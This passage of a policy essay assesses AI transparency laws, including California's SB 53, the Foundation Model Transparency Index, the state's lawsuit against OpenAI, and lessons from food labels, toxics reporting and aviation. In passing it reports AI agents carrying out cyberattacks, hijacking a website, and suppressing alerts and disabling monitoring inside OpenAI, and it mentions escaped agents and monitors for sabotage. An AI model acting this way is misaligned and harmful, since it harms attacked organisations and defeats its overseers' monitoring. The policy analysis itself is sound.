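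Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to clearly announce 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. If these omissions were only oversights, the two rates would probably be closer. But a weaker commitment is sometimes a sensible correction, and the measurements involve considerable judgement. An AI system did the first round of classification, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and no second person classified them independently.

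SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list what it changed. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its main safety policy since version 2.2, so readers can see every edit. It has been less open with the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. Zhu found a list of changes covering four versions, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside the company could check it. A duty to keep old versions online and itemise every material change would take developers very little work and reveal nothing about how to build a model.

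### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest-running measurement of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many uses. Each edition of the index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the compute used in its final training run. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

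| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six | 41 | 95 |

These averages are a poor guide to whether companies became more open. Much of the rise in 2024 came from letting companies reveal new information in submitted reports. In 2025 the researchers kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged, rewrote or merged others to produce 36, added 55 new ones, and made some of the criteria stricter. The clearest evidence of decline comes from individual disclosures. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies were also less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 that the researchers approached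 submitted reports, but only 7 of 23 did in 2025.

In 2025, companies disclosed least about how they built their models, scoring an average of 9.2 out of 34 points (27%), compared with 46% on the models themselves and 49% on distribution and use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of those 34 points. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque subjects in every edition, although several companies revealed some compute figures in 2024.

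Companies published many test results but often described their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. This omission makes the scores harder to trust, because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

The index weights all disclosures equally, so a company gets as much credit for revealing its water use as for publishing its risk evaluations. IBM scored 95, but it isn't among the developers whose models cause the most concern. The index measures whether information is public, not whether it is true or whether anyone acted on it. It covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, before the EU's duties and SB 53 took effect, so it can only serve as a baseline for judging those laws.

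The baseline suggests why laws might be necessary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

### SB 53 in its first year

The Carnegie Endowment published its report on implementing SB 53 ten months after the law took effect. Ziosi and colleagues wrote it mainly as a guide for the officials who implement the law. The choices they discuss include which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should decide which incident reports need attention first. The law can't do much until the state settles how to prioritize reports, because officials may otherwise get to urgent ones too late.

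Few people can judge such documents, and the state recruits from the same small group of experts as the companies it oversees. One of the report's writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports, and another works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI.

Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that it offered no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This prediction was fair, given that Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and Reuters uncovered a May incident in which AI agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the May incident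 either.

Legislators had weakened the bill on both points. An earlier draft required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law has no such requirement. In a later analysis, the committee noted that amendments had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Near misses are often the best warning of a catastrophe, so this change was a serious loss.

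The state eventually turned to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI by 2 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

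The complaint alleges at least 80 cyber incidents. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also says every major laboratory has found the same problem.

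Disclosure had consequences here. OpenAI changed its safeguards after the attack became public, though it might have done so anyway, since the attack also alarmed the company. The state used OpenAI's own publications in its lawsuit, including an October statement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But the state sued nearly four months after the attack, and a judge may take much longer to order anything. A state that must sue to change a company's conduct will usually be too late to stop a fast-moving danger.

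### Food labels, factories and air traffic control

Other industries have had disclosure duties for much longer. Shen and colleagues compare AI transparency laws with American nutrition labels and describe three fallacies in legislators' assumptions: that the disclosures they require will serve their goals, that companies will make them accurately, and that accurate disclosures will change behaviour.

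Their main example of the first fallacy is copyright. A novelist can't learn from a summary of training data whether a company used her book. She would need to query the dataset itself, which no current policy requires developers to allow. The same mistake is possible with catastrophic risk, because a regulator can't determine from a figure for training compute whether a developer can control its model.

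Food labels show that companies' disclosures can be inaccurate. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Officials later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Officials can measure vitamin content fairly easily in a laboratory, but they would find it much harder to check whether an AI developer had tested its model properly.

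On the third fallacy, which concerns the reader, Shen and colleagues argue that accurate labels do little if people can't understand them or have no better product to choose. They recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret them for everyone else. This seems right for frontier AI, because the public has no practical way to boycott a model that a company uses only internally.

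The US Toxics Release Inventory is a more encouraging case. A 1986 law made factories report how much of certain chemicals they released each year, and the government first published the figures in June 1989. In a 1995 study, the political scientist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication, compared with what the wider market would have predicted. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen reported in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Some companies acted before the figures were published. Monsanto, for example, promised in 1988 to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%.

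Some of the reported improvement was not real, though. Factories had to report only if they used more than a threshold amount of a chemical, so a plant that dropped just below the threshold no longer appeared in the figures, even though it still polluted. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could explain up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with government air monitor readings and found that the monitors did not always show the large reductions companies had reported.

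Public pressure works less well when people are reporting their own mistakes. Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 incident reports a year, because they risked punishment and journalists could obtain the reports. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory and the reports confidential, and it protected controllers who reported promptly from punishment, except for serious misconduct such as gross negligence. They filed more than 900 reports in the first year, according to a 2003 account by Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Denmark's air traffic control service. This is an insider's before-and-after comparison, and several rules changed at once. But errors can't have become sixty times as common in a year, so the increase is hard to explain without the protection from blame.

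### Applying this to rare catastrophes

Factories release chemicals every year, so researchers can see whether the amounts fall. A law's effect on catastrophes is harder to measure because one may never have happened before. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year and a disclosure law halves it. The chance of getting through 20 years safely is then 0.99²⁰, or 82%, compared with 0.98²⁰, or 67%, without the law. Two decades without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the law had worked.

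Researchers can count near misses sooner, but the count can mislead. If a law cut the actual number from 80 a year to 40 and raised the share companies reported from 25% to 75%, reports would rise from 20 to 30, and the law would seem to have failed.

Investors may also react differently to AI disclosures than to pollution reports. A large toxic release suggests future costs and doesn't make a company's products more attractive. A report that a model is dangerously good at hacking also shows how capable the model is, so it could easily raise the company's value. Investor pressure is more likely to help when a disclosure reveals incompetence, such as a monitoring system that agents can switch off.

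The lesson from aviation applies better, because a near miss and a catastrophe can have the same cause. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. AI companies that use similar test environments could learn from one another's reports of escaped agents.

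But pilots and controllers mostly report their own errors, and they have good reason to want safe flights. An AI developer may be reporting a fault in its most valuable product. Confidentiality spares the developer embarrassment but not the cost of delaying a launch.

### How a reporting duty can backfire

A duty to report bad results can discourage testing, as Kolt and colleagues warned. SB 53 could have this effect, because developers send the state summaries of the internal-use assessments they have made. A developer that makes only a brief assessment can send a brief summary and still be honest about what it knows.

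Vague disclosure can also be the rational choice for a developer. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement through the unfair competition law that Bonta is using against OpenAI, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. By contrast, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Although a court can count many violations in a single case, a company's lawyers will worry much more about admitting what is in the training data than about describing it too loosely.

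The OpenAI lawsuit could have a similar effect. Part of the case is that the company's safety promises were deceptive, and some of the evidence comes from its own reports. Punishing a company for misleading the public is reasonable, but other developers may conclude that they should promise less and publish fewer of their failures. Redaction gives them another way to disclose less, as METR found when Anthropic removed most of its strongest evidence.

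Developers can also improve the number they disclose without improving safety. A company that must report how much sabotage its monitors catch could test them only on obvious sabotage. One that must report training runs above a compute threshold could stay just below it, like the factories in Massachusetts. Developers could also disclose too much. Shen and colleagues note that after the United States required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it, because companies are less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting. An AI developer could list every risk it can think of, leaving readers to guess which ones it takes seriously.

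### Checking the reports

Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead officials about their internal models, because regulators can later use the written reports against them. But they accept that outsiders can't confirm those reports without access to the models. The written record deters false reports only if somebody is likely to discover the truth. With a 10% chance of discovery, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $100,000. To deter a company from hiding a fault that would cost $10 million to fix, the fine would have to exceed $100 million, or inspectors would have to catch far more false reports.

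Mandatory testing would make it harder for developers to avoid discovering problems by not looking for them. In November 2026, experts advising California's governor recommended that the state set baseline standards and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Inspectors would need to run some of these tests without notice so developers could not prepare a model for them.

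California has also begun to regulate auditors through two new laws, though neither requires developers to have an audit, despite the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. That article quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind one of the laws: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors must register from 2029, though the governor has brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months.

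These rules leave an important conflict of interest in place. Bauer-Kahan herself pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The state could avoid this by choosing the auditor and paying it from a fee on all developers, though it would still need enough qualified people.

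Auditors can check some reports against physical records. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its data centre's logs show 20,000 chips running for 90 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, the chips could have done about 6.2 × 10²⁵. The auditor should then ask what the developer did with the other half. It may have gone to experiments or serving customers, but it could also have trained an undeclared model. The method fails if the developer secretly rented more chips elsewhere, and it can't show whether the declared model is dangerous.

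Cryptography may let a developer prove what data it trained on without revealing that data. The developer would publish a digital fingerprint of the data before a training run and later prove that it used nothing else. Shen and colleagues treat this as a subject for research because the methods are still too inefficient for large models. A fingerprint also changes completely if someone alters a single word, so the method can't show that two slightly different documents are essentially the same.

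### Protecting people who report, and acting on what they say

An employee may know something that will never appear in a log, such as that managers cancelled a test because they expected a bad result. SB 53 lets protected employees sue a developer that retaliates against them (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Extending this protection to all staff and contractors would help, but whistleblowers can report only what they know, and fewer people will know enough at a company that stops its teams from sharing information with each other.

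A safe harbour for prompt reporting would apply the Danish approach to companies. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $5 million in penalties, while hiding it carries a 20% chance of a $20 million penalty. Hiding it costs $4 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent. If the law waived $3 million for a report made within 72 hours, reporting would cost $2 million, less than hiding the incident. The waiver should not cover recklessness, false statements or repeated failures to fix the same fault, because companies could then take any risk they liked and reduce the penalty by reporting promptly.

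If an honest report means withdrawing a model worth $1 billion, no waiver can make up for the loss, and the developer has a strong reason to hide the fault. Officials who learn of the fault need the power to act. The experts advising California's governor also proposed letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News. This power would do more than any additional report could to help officials act on what they learn. It could also make developers more reluctant to report, so a state that adopts it will need inspectors who can find serious faults on their own.
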